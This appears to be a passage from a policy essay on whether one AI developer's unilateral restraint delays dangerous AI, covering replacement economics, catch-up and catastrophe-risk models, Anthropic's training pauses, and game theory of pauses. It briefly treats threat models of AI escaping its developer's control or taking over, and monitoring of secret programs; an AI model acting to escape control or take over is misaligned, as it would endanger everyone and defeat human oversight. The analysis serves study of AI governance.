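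Three years later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced he had edited the embryos of twin girls who had just been born. A third child with edited genes was born later. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The same year a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said he wanted to edit embryos too, but the Russian health ministry called such work premature.

Grace lists human genetic modification among the valuable technologies that concerns about safety or ethics have slowed. She points out that countries barely pursue it, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. Many other laboratories had the skill to do what He Jiankui did, but his criminal conviction gave them a strong reason not to.

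This restraint was remarkably successful at keeping the number of edited children very low, but if the goal was to prevent anyone from ever being born with edits they could pass on, it failed within three years because of one man with a small team.

### Why a market replaces only part

Economists have studied replacement most carefully in fossil fuels, where companies and governments have long argued that leaving coal or oil in the ground is pointless because someone else will extract it.

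When one producer withholds some oil, the price rises a little. Other producers respond by pumping more, and buyers respond by using less. The price stops rising when these two responses together make up for the missing oil. For a producer too small to dominate the market,

share replaced = s / (s + d)

where s is the percentage by which other producers increase their output when the price rises by 1 percent, and d is the percentage by which buyers cut their consumption. If s and d are equal, other producers replace half of the missing oil. If s is twice d, they replace two thirds. Full replacement requires either that buyers ignore the price entirely or that other producers can expand without limit at no extra cost per barrel.

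Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute applied this reasoning in 2014 to Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline from Canada to the United States. They estimated that each extra barrel produced would raise world oil consumption by 0.6 barrels, so if a producer withholds a barrel, others replace about 0.4 of it. In a later analysis of California, they put the replaced share between 0.4 and 0.8. The range is wide because nobody knows s and d very precisely, but all of it is well below one.

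Two courts have rejected claims of full replacement. In *WildEarth Guardians v. BLM* (2017), environmental groups challenged the Bureau of Land Management over leases for about two billion tons of coal in Wyoming. The agency had assumed that if it refused the leases, other mines would supply the same amount of coal, so national emissions would not change. The appeals court found no support for that assumption in the agency's record and called it irrational because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. The court told the agency to redo its analysis but left the leases in force.

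In *Gloucester Resources v. Minister for Planning* (2019), a company wanted to open a coal mine near a small town in New South Wales. It argued that if the mine were refused, steelmakers would buy their coal from other mines. Brian Preston, the chief judge of the state's Land and Environment Court, found this speculative, since the company had not shown that other mines would open or expand to fill the gap. He refused permission, partly because of the mine's effects on the landscape and the town.

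Neither court measured the replaced share. Both put the burden of proof on the party that relied on replacement, which seems right because replacement is a factual claim and that party stood to gain from it. Courts have not always done this. In 2016 the Queensland Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that accepted that power stations would burn the same amount of coal with or without another coal mine, Alpha.

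AI services are a market too, so if a developer withdrew a chatbot, its rivals would probably replace only part of the everyday use.

Computing power may behave differently. A developer that stops training large models and stops buying chips leaves more chips for its rivals. When chip factories already run at full capacity, a slightly lower price won't reduce the number they make, so rivals will get every chip the developer gave up, and replacement is complete, at least for the hardware. The developer can avoid this by still buying chips and using them for something else, such as safety research, though that is expensive.

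### When one is enough

When others replace only part of the coal that someone holds back, the climate still benefits, because the harm from burning coal adds up ton by ton and a 60 percent reduction prevents roughly 60 percent of the harm. The harm from a catastrophe that can happen only once doesn't accumulate this way.

As with would-be misusers, halving the number of actors can leave most of the risk in place. If 20 laboratories each have an independent 10 percent chance of doing something dangerous within ten years, and half make a binding promise never to do it, the expected number of such acts falls from two to one, but the chance of at least one falls only from 88 to 65 percent. The promises would halve the expected harm if each act harmed a few people, as with edited embryos, but would reduce the risk by only about a quarter if a single act were enough to cause a catastrophe.

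A market also limits replacement in a way that a race may not. Each extra barrel that other producers pump pushes the price back down and makes the next barrel less profitable, so they replace only part of the missing oil. When the leader in a race drops out, the full prize for coming first remains, and several rivals may pursue it at once.

A single event either happens or doesn't, so replacement has to be expressed as a probability, such as a 40 percent chance that the event would have happened anyway. The fossil fuel estimates measure how production responds to price, so they don't provide that probability.

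### Restraint that nobody remembers

These cases don't show how often others step in, because they are famous, and a technology rarely becomes famous if someone declines to build it and nobody else does. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, proposed a 10-gigaton weapon, with hundreds of thousands of times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Few people have heard of it, because it was never built.

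The effect on people's impressions could be large. Suppose actors held back in 100 cases and someone else stepped in 40 times. If historians remember half of those 40 cases but only a tenth of the other 60, they will know of 20 cases where someone stepped in and 6 where nobody did. They would conclude that others step in 77 percent of the time, when the true figure is 40 percent.

Grace tries to correct for this by listing technologies that she thinks would be valuable but that people have pursued much more slowly than they could have. Her list includes human cloning, geoengineering and vaccines against strep A. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium, she reports, killed 500,000 people a year. She also points out that progress can stall without anybody trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed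 bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. This delay suggests that economic demand doesn't guarantee that someone will step in.

A list like this can overstate how well people can resist a valuable technology, because some technologies stay unbuilt only because they aren't worth building. Grace herself suggests that biological and chemical weapons may not be very useful. Frontier AI, unlike a 10-gigaton bomb, already earns its developers a great deal of money. Its value is closer to that of penicillin, but far more companies are working on it than worked on penicillin.

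Replacement can also stay hidden. More than five groups copied GPT-2, and the public would not have known about most of them if OpenAI had not mentioned them. The Soviet biological weapons program is a much more serious example. American officials had suspected since the Sverdlovsk leak that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, but Western governments did not understand the scale of the program until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

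## How much time does one developer's restraint buy?

Stopping one developer may delay a dangerous system even if somebody else is certain to build one eventually. If premise 2 is true, there is little or no delay, because somebody else would build one about as soon. Whether it is true depends on how many other developers there are and how far behind they are.

Suppose that N equally good developers are each working towards a dangerous system. Each needs 10 years on average, and its chance of finishing in the next month is always the same, however long it has been working. (Mathematically, these are independent exponential waiting times.) Then

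expected time until the first one finishes = 10/N years

With five developers, the first finishes after an average of 2.0 years. If one leaves, the average rises to 2.5 years, so its restraint adds six months. One developer leaving would add five years if there were two developers, and about six weeks if there were ten.

The six-month delay is an average of two outcomes. One time in five, the developer that left would have finished first, and its exit delays the first finish by 2.5 years on average. The other four times, another developer would have finished first anyway, so the exit causes no delay.

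This model has no leader, because a developer that has worked for nine years is no closer to finishing than one that started yesterday. In a real race, people know roughly who is ahead, and the next developer has usually done most of the same work. If the leader drops out, the delay is at most roughly the time the next developer needs to catch up, provided it can keep up the pace alone afterwards. If a developer behind the leader drops out, there may be no delay at all.

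Suppose four American companies are on course to finish one month apart, and a Chinese company would finish six months after the last of them. If only the leader stops, the world gains one month, and if only the second company stops, it gains nothing. If all four stop, the world gains nine months, six of them because the fourth company stopped too.

### How far ahead are the leaders?

Companies rarely reveal when they first reach a capability, so most estimates compare models that are already public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how long ago a public closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows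 by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general capability, where the research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, dated October 16, 2026 on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, reports a gap of six to seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

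The top American companies are closer to each other than that. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November passage in which Amodei wrote that they are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The autumn's index scores of 59, 58 and 57 for Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fit his description.

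All of these comparisons could be wrong by months in either direction, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes. A developer deciding whether to stop would need to know about its rivals' unreleased models, which it can't see.

### Why catching up can take longer than the lead

A rival that is six months behind may need more than six months to catch up once the leader stops, because it has been learning from the leader. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker models whose outputs they could use to train their own (distillation). Amodei makes a related concession about his own company, that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

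Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this into a model with two countries, a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. In the simplest version,

follower's speed = a + δG

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the capability gap and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

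Suppose the gap is 6 units and the follower moves 1 unit a month, so it is six months behind. Its own research supplies 0.2 of that unit and diffusion supplies 0.8. If the leader moves at the same speed, the gap stays at 6. If the leader halts, the follower starts to close the gap, but the smaller the gap gets, the less there is left to learn. After six months the follower has covered about 70 percent of the distance and its speed has dropped to 0.45 units a month. It needs roughly another six months to cover the rest. In general,

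catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

which gives 12 months here. A follower that moved at 1 unit a month entirely through its own research would have caught up in six.

The doubling is an input to Gan's model. Both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan worked out how much diffusion would reconcile them. In the full model, where research also speeds up over time, diffusion would have to supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share. If it were 41 percent, a follower with the same six-month lag would catch up in 7.6 months.

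A catch-up time of 12 months may be too long for China. Gan's follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would support. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one, which would give China 11 percent as much as the United States. If China used its chips as productively as the United States does, its catch-up time would be between 7.6 and 9.1 months under Gan's alternative calculations.

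For a single company, the relevant rival is usually another American company with a similar number of chips. In Gan's model, a follower that has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research needs only 4.4 months to make up a six-month lag, because it now has more chips than the leader had at the same stage. A company that halts alone therefore can't count on gaining much more time than its lead, and may gain less.

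### What a year's pause does to the risk

Gan also calculates how pauses affect the probability of catastrophe. The model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leading developer gets from the first point to the second in 18 months. In the model, a powerful AI system is dangerous for as long as it is used, and training a stronger one adds to the danger. Safety research accumulates knowledge that reduces both dangers.

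If neither country pauses, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent, with 67 points coming from the leader's systems and 13 from the follower's. Here is how that changes with a pause, along with Gan's results for a takeoff that lasts twice as long:

| | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| Best pause by the leader alone | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
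| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

Gan states that these scenario outputs are not estimates of catastrophe risk. The starting danger is the same 75 percent that Gan used for three labs, applied here to a single country at full speed. The comparisons between rows are more informative than the percentages themselves.

In the 18-month case, the leader's best policy on its own is to pause at the start, shift its research computing power to safety, and restart after 12 months, just as the follower catches up. By Gan's formulas, a year of this work makes every later model nearly 90 percent less dangerous than it would otherwise be. If both countries paused for the same 12 months, the risk would be 27 percent, only slightly lower than the 29 percent when the leader pauses alone. The main advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer. With the slower takeoff, the leader's best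 policy is to pause at month 14.8 for about 12 months, but the result is much worse.

The 29 percent figure also depends on the assumption in Gan's main version that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, for example by stopping its program. If the follower finishes too, the leader's pause reduces the risk only from 99 to 94 percent, and even a 24-month mutual pause leaves it at 79 percent.

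Quitting is also very different from pausing and restarting. If the leader halted at the start and never resumed, Gan's equations imply that the follower, with nobody to learn from, would finish around month 48, instead of the leader finishing in month 18. This 30-month delay is far longer than the catch-up time because the follower is so slow on its own. But the probability of catastrophe would still be a little over 60 percent, almost all of it from the follower, which does less safety research. These figures assume that a whole country quits. If one company quit, the other American companies would stay in the race, and the follower could still learn from them.

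The figures for mutual pauses assume that both sides comply to the end. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret program can catch up faster the later it starts. Gan's follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning, but only 5.74 if it started after two years. The paper's main example of an agreement uses invented national payoffs and monitoring costs. In that example, cooperation is worth the cost of monitoring only until month 18.9, before either of the mutual pauses in the table would end. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 31.8.

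### When slowing down at home raises the risk

Some ways of slowing down can make a country's own AI systems safer but the world more dangerous. Gan tests a monthly ceiling on risk, under which the leading country slows down whenever its risk would exceed the ceiling. This would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent if there were no foreign rival, but it raises the global probability from 80 to 97 percent when the follower is racing.

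The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, because three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months. The leader therefore spends a long time near the top with very capable models, while the follower reaches almost the same level with less safety knowledge. The follower's contribution rises from 13 points to 47.

A rule that AI research must use models from several months earlier has a similar fault. It is a small handicap when progress is slow but a large one when progress is fast, because a model several months old is then far behind the newest one. This rule too lowers the developer's own risk, to 68 percent, but it raises the global risk to 87 percent.

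Limits that spread the delay over the whole period work better. If the leader spends 5 percent of its computing power on capability research and 25 percent on safety throughout, the global risk falls to 41 percent. But limits can also slow the leader too much. In Gan's earlier model of three competing labs, the best common rule allowed only 0.06 percent for capability research. A leader that followed this rule while racing a foreign rival would fall behind after about 13.6 months.

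### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced two steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for its competitors. One was to delay its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

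As a second step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

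The six-week pause in training delays progress by much less than six weeks because the rest of the research continues. Anthropic's existing models still help its engineers, who keep improving their methods, and a training run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned since November. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls the result of delaying training an "algorithmic overhang". A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, which outsiders can't easily check.

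The 14-day wait does more because it applies again to every new model. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of wide distributions.

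Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model separately and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches 84 days by multiplying 14 days by six generations of models. He assumes no progress during each wait, so his figure is better read as an upper limit, but he still thinks it is hopelessly inadequate.

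Lifland's estimates assume the wait stays in force throughout the takeoff. A developer's wait delays the world by the same amount only if nobody else gets there first. Suppose Anthropic loses four weeks by waiting. If its nearest rival is two weeks behind and does not wait, the world gains two weeks and Anthropic loses its lead. If Anthropic was not ahead before the wait, the world gains nothing. The longer wait that Amodei wants would bind every American company, so it would delay them all at once.

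But the 60- to 90-day wait is a form of the rule that raised global risk in Gan's simulation, because it also makes researchers use older models. If China did not observe the wait, most of the slowdown might come in the last and most dangerous months. The 14-day version is probably too short to do much harm or good.

A limit on computing power could delay catastrophe longer than one developer's restraint. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting AI companies to using 15 percent of their computing power for capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year would most likely still be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use it to put a more lasting policy in place.

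Restraint may also slow a developer less than it appears to. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a company that avoids such delays by working more carefully might keep up with one that rushes. Its restraint would then give the world no extra time, but its systems might still be safer.

### What is the time worth?

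If a catastrophe were certain to kill everyone, delaying it by a month would give about 8 billion people another month of life. If advanced AI is likely to go well, the same delay does harm, because people will die of diseases that AI might have cured. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares the choice to that of a patient with heart disease who can have a risky operation now or live with a small but growing daily risk of death. The patient's decision should depend partly on whether a more skillful surgeon will be available later.

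The equivalent question for AI is whether anyone will know how to build it more safely after the delay. About 5 million people die in the world each month. Even if AI would have saved all of them, a month's delay would save more lives than were lost by waiting if it lowered the probability of human extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. This threshold is easy to meet if researchers use the month well, but a delay that leaves the risk unchanged does not meet it.

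Gan's simulations separate the value of time from the value of safety work. If the leader pauses for 12 months but gives all its computing power to customers, the global risk falls only from 80 to 71 percent, even though some safety learning continues without dedicated computing power. If the leader does not pause but shifts computing power from customers to safety, raising safety's share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk falls to 57 percent. Pausing and moving the research computing power into safety lowers it to 29 percent.

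A developer worried about losing its lead could also keep its pace and serve fewer customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds that this can reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is lower. For the same loss of service to customers, the best rule that also slowed capability research reduced it by less than one additional percentage point. The result leaves out foreign rivals and assumes that safety research keeps producing useful knowledge at a predictable rate, which people disagree about.

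Gould and Bostock quote Amodei as writing that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years. If Lifland is right, no American pause that fits within the lead over China is long enough, with or without diffusion. If Amodei is right, a lead of 6 to 12 months might provide much of the time needed, but only if all the leading American companies pause together. Whichever of them is right, a company that is two months ahead and pauses alone has only two months before the next one catches up.

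Developers can do some useful work in a few weeks. annawang proposes that they register each new version of a model with an auditor and then use it only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days. Finding a serious flaw before thousands of copies of the model start doing research could be worth much more than the delay.

Better security can also create more time. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lowers the risk from 29 to 25 percent even if the leader pauses for the same 12 months. It also extends the leader's longest safe pause to 15.2 months, and pausing that long lowers the risk to 18 percent. Anthropic's decision to use part of its six weeks to protect its weights therefore looks more sensible than the two or three days of delay would suggest. The benefit will be much smaller, though, if its closest competitors' models are easy to steal, because a thief needs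 only one leading company to be careless.

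## Can one developer's restraint lead others to hold back?

One developer's restraint could delay dangerous systems by years instead of months if its rivals held back too. Premise 4 is that the others will build such systems whatever one developer does. Whether this is true depends on what a rival would gain by racing alone and what the rivals expect of each other.

### Two games

Game theorists describe such choices with tables of payoffs. The first table comes from *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use it to set out a view they later reject. In each cell, A's payoff comes first and B's second. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

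| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If A holds back, B gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If A races, B gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. B therefore races either way, and so does A, although both would be better off if neither did. Premise 4 is true in this game.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a rushed system might escape its developer's control.

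| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game, in which B does best by copying A. If B sees A stop and believes that A means it, B stops too, so premise 4 is false. But if B has to choose without knowing what A will do, racing guarantees B a payoff of 2, while holding back gives it 3 if A also holds back and 0 if A races. B should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that A will. Two developers who would both rather stop can end up racing because neither trusts the other enough.

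Trust is harder with more developers, and one developer's example helps only a little until others join it. Suppose B has four rivals that decide independently, and B gets 3 only if all of them hold back. B should then hold back only if each rival is more than 90 percent likely to do so. Once one rival has visibly stopped, each of the other three must still be 87 percent likely to hold back.

Restraint can spread even in a prisoner's dilemma if the developers play it repeatedly. Suppose A holds back each month until it finds B racing, and then races too. Over six months, B gets 18 by holding back but only 14 by racing from the start (4 in the first month and 2 in each of the next five). A's strategy works best if neither side knows when the race will end, since B would gain by racing in a known final month. It fails if B can win before A notices.

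### Which game does AI resemble?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that the first table misdescribes AI, and in effect they describe an assurance game instead. They argue that racing increases the danger to everyone, including the winner, and that the winner may not be able to dominate the others. Both points reduce the value of racing while others hold back. They accept that a country might be right to race if its opponent were certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and think that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too.

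*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two countries that might build superintelligence. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. A country that pauses takes full precautions and can still win later. Everything then depends on how bad the countries think a catastrophe would be, compared with how good it would be to win safely. The paper's formulas give these results for a contest in which the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology:

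| Cost of catastrophe ÷ benefit of a safe win | Evenly matched countries | One country far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2.5 | Each holds back if it expects the other to | The leader holds back and the laggard races |
| 5 | Each holds back if it expects the other to | The leader holds back and the laggard follows |
| 20 | Both hold back, whatever the other does | Both hold back, whatever the other does |

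"Far ahead" here means that the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both countries followed the same policy. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent. When the ratio is 2.5, that gain is enough to make the laggard race. A bigger lead therefore makes the leader more willing to pause but the laggard less willing to follow.

Evenly matched countries move from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when the ratio passes about 1.6. The threshold falls to about 0.8 if the loser still gets 30 percent of the benefit of winning. Anyone who thinks racing carries a 15 percent risk of human extinction would presumably put the ratio far above either figure. But countries act on what their leaders believe, and a president who dismisses the danger will act as if the ratio were close to zero.

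The paper argues that perceptions are changing, citing warnings from researchers, new government safety institutes and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought that AI threatens humanity. It concludes that competition still dominates but that a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume. Most of this evidence is about researchers and the public, though, and governments are often less worried than their voters. The model also leaves out companies and includes only two countries. The authors expect that adding more countries would make pauses harder to sustain.

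In an assurance game, better monitoring could give the players the confidence they lack. *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a report by a group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. The group assumes that world leaders would prefer to pause if they could be confident that others were pausing too, or that they would soon detect any cheating. It concludes that a pause of at least ten years would then be feasible. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. If the group is right, the problem of verification can be solved, but the group assumes that leaders are in an assurance game.

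### The dispute over stopping first

In the autumn of 2026, people who agreed that AI was very dangerous publicly argued about whether a careful company should stop on its own. The blogger Scott Alexander started the argument with his essay "Against SURA", where SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition, which covers the views that safety-minded companies must stop, that their safety-minded employees should quit, and that safety-minded countries should restrict AI, even if they expect the race to continue without them.

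Alexander's first choice is a global pause, Plan A. He thinks it probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of survival therefore lies in Plan C, his name for everything people might do if the race goes on. In Buterin's summary of the plan (*Contra Scott on SURA*, 2026), the safety-minded companies first widen their lead, then agree among themselves to pause just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. They use their lead to make one system safe, and release it just before careless companies catch up.

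A company that has already quit can't do any of this. Quitting achieves most if others follow, but then a negotiated pause might have worked as well. If nobody follows, the world has lost a careful developer when it most needed one. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees with Alexander and adds an economic reason. Monitoring and delays are expensive, and a company can afford them only with a lead and some market power. Decker argues that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and take more risks.

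Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied that Alexander had attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a pause that ends if it does not lead others to pause. The company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and move the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. It could write a definition of the pause that suits its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating one with competitors, and then invite them to help improve it.

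Irving argues that conditional promises are not simply easier to obtain, even though a company that says "we will stop if you stop" may seem to risk nothing. To keep such a promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will react, which companies seldom do. Unlike a company that stops first, it has to decide, for example, whether a rival that cancels its largest training run but continues to train its existing models has stopped.

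However, the company will need to answer that question later, when it decides whether enough others have followed or whether to resume. Irving's plan postpones the difficulty, but it has one advantage over a promise alone, which is that rivals will by then have seen the company stop. In an assurance game, that may be the evidence they needed before stopping too.

Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause may well fail and the world should prepare for that. But he thinks this fact about the world as a whole doesn't determine what any particular company or person should do. Some people can prepare for a continuing race while others stop and raise the alarm. He expects that reasonable forms of stopping would help even if the race continued, though he says this isn't certain. He also thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very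 good reason not to stop. It is a separate moral question whether building it is wrong even when stopping would achieve nothing.

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that every company can see itself as the careful one. He considers Plan C practically the same as openly nationalist calls to win the race, because both rest on the idea that "we are the good guys". He cites Alexander's own earlier principle that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right than for those who are wrong, whereas racing works equally well for both.

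Buterin objects that if all companies followed Plan C, they would all race. In a prisoner's dilemma, this would not by itself persuade any company to stop, since each gains by racing whatever the others do. The objection matters more in an assurance game, where a company that announces Plan C gives its rivals a reason to expect it to race, and therefore a reason to race themselves. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he prefers a mutual pause or, failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that they might not manage to arrange one.

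### What they disagree about

Much of the dispute depends on three estimates, which made-up numbers can illustrate. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent if a careful company keeps developing AI, 50 percent if it quits for good and nobody follows, and 10 percent if everyone follows. Quitting then reduces the risk only if the chance that everyone follows is more than 25 percent. Alexander would reasonably put the chance lower than that.

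Now suppose the company tries Irving's limited pause and loses only a little of its lead if the attempt fails. The risk then rises to 42 percent instead of 50, and the pause is worth trying if the chance that everyone follows is above about 6 percent. Alexander and Irving could therefore agree about how rivals are likely to behave and still make different recommendations, because they are evaluating different policies.

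The danger of the careful company's own system matters just as much. If the risk is 90 percent when the company carries on and 91 percent when it quits alone, quitting makes sense even if the chance that everyone follows is only slightly more than 1 percent. Mowshowitz is unsure whether alignment is close to hopeless in a continuing race, but he respects the people who think so. Decker is far more optimistic and sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he has less reason to give up a lead now.

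They also disagree about how long the lead is. Amodei speaks of a few months, while CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spend on safety when it matters (*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, 2026). A lead that short weakens Alexander's objection to stopping, because the company would give up very little by stopping. It weakens Plan C even more, because that plan depends on having time to spend.

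Plan C also works only if premise 4 is at least partly false. The plan requires the careful companies to agree among themselves to pause at the most dangerous and most profitable moment of the race. If they can do that later, it is hard to see why they could not begin with a smaller pause now. Alexander could answer that the danger will be more obvious by then. That would help, but companies would also gain more by breaking the agreement.

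### Did Anthropic's example spread?

The best-known case of AI companies following a competitor is the publication of safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025.

That order suggests imitation, but the other developers also had other reasons to publish safety policies. METR had helped develop the idea and was recommending it to developers in general. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to have one. Even without Anthropic's example, the others would probably have published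 something, though perhaps later or in a weaker form. All of these companies also kept training more capable models, so even if they copied Anthropic, they adopted a way of managing risk and did not slow down.

In his November essay, Amodei explains how one developer can influence others through what he calls the "race to the top". Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

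His account is plausible, and he was in a position to see this happen, but he is also describing the success of his own strategy. Mowshowitz worries that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about the practice, which would mislead the companies they turn down. A better test would be whether practices that recruits often mention spread sooner than practices that are as easy to adopt but that recruits never mention.

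The mechanism should also work better for some practices than others. A company can publish a risk report or admit outside evaluators without falling behind. But if it delays training its next model by six months, it may lose the researchers it hoped to attract, unless they care more about caution than about working on the best models.

Amodei admits that although a company can do more to raise other companies' standards when it leads, leading also speeds up the field. He adds that a company can still have some influence without leading. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic leads others to copy both its safety practices and its pace, and he considers this a bad trade because he thinks the practices fall far short of what is needed. CA23 is negative about Anthropic's strategy overall but finds that it has probably improved some competitors' practices.

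Both effects could be real, and either could outweigh the other. In the earlier example of one careful developer among four careless ones, a difference of half a percentage point in each rival's risk was enough to change whether the careful developer should leave. Nobody has measured either effect anywhere near that precisely.

### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow such research deliberately. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao.

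They did not ask anyone to slow down yet and made no promises themselves. Their statement says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

We would expect people in an assurance game to say all this, but people in a prisoner's dilemma could say it too, because there everybody wants an enforceable agreement and nobody wants to go first. The two games differ in what a company would do if it saw its rivals stop, and we can't learn that from a signature.

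Even so, the statement may have made a later pause easier. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps to establish common knowledge that the companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. If a developer needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back, a public request for the means to slow down from the rival's chief scientist helps, though that scientist may not control the company's decision.

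### "We will do the same"

Amodei's September 2026 essay proposed three steps to slow the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Next, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, governments would seek a global agreement. The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. It did not require the company to slow down, and Amodei left limits on speed to the steps that need coordination.

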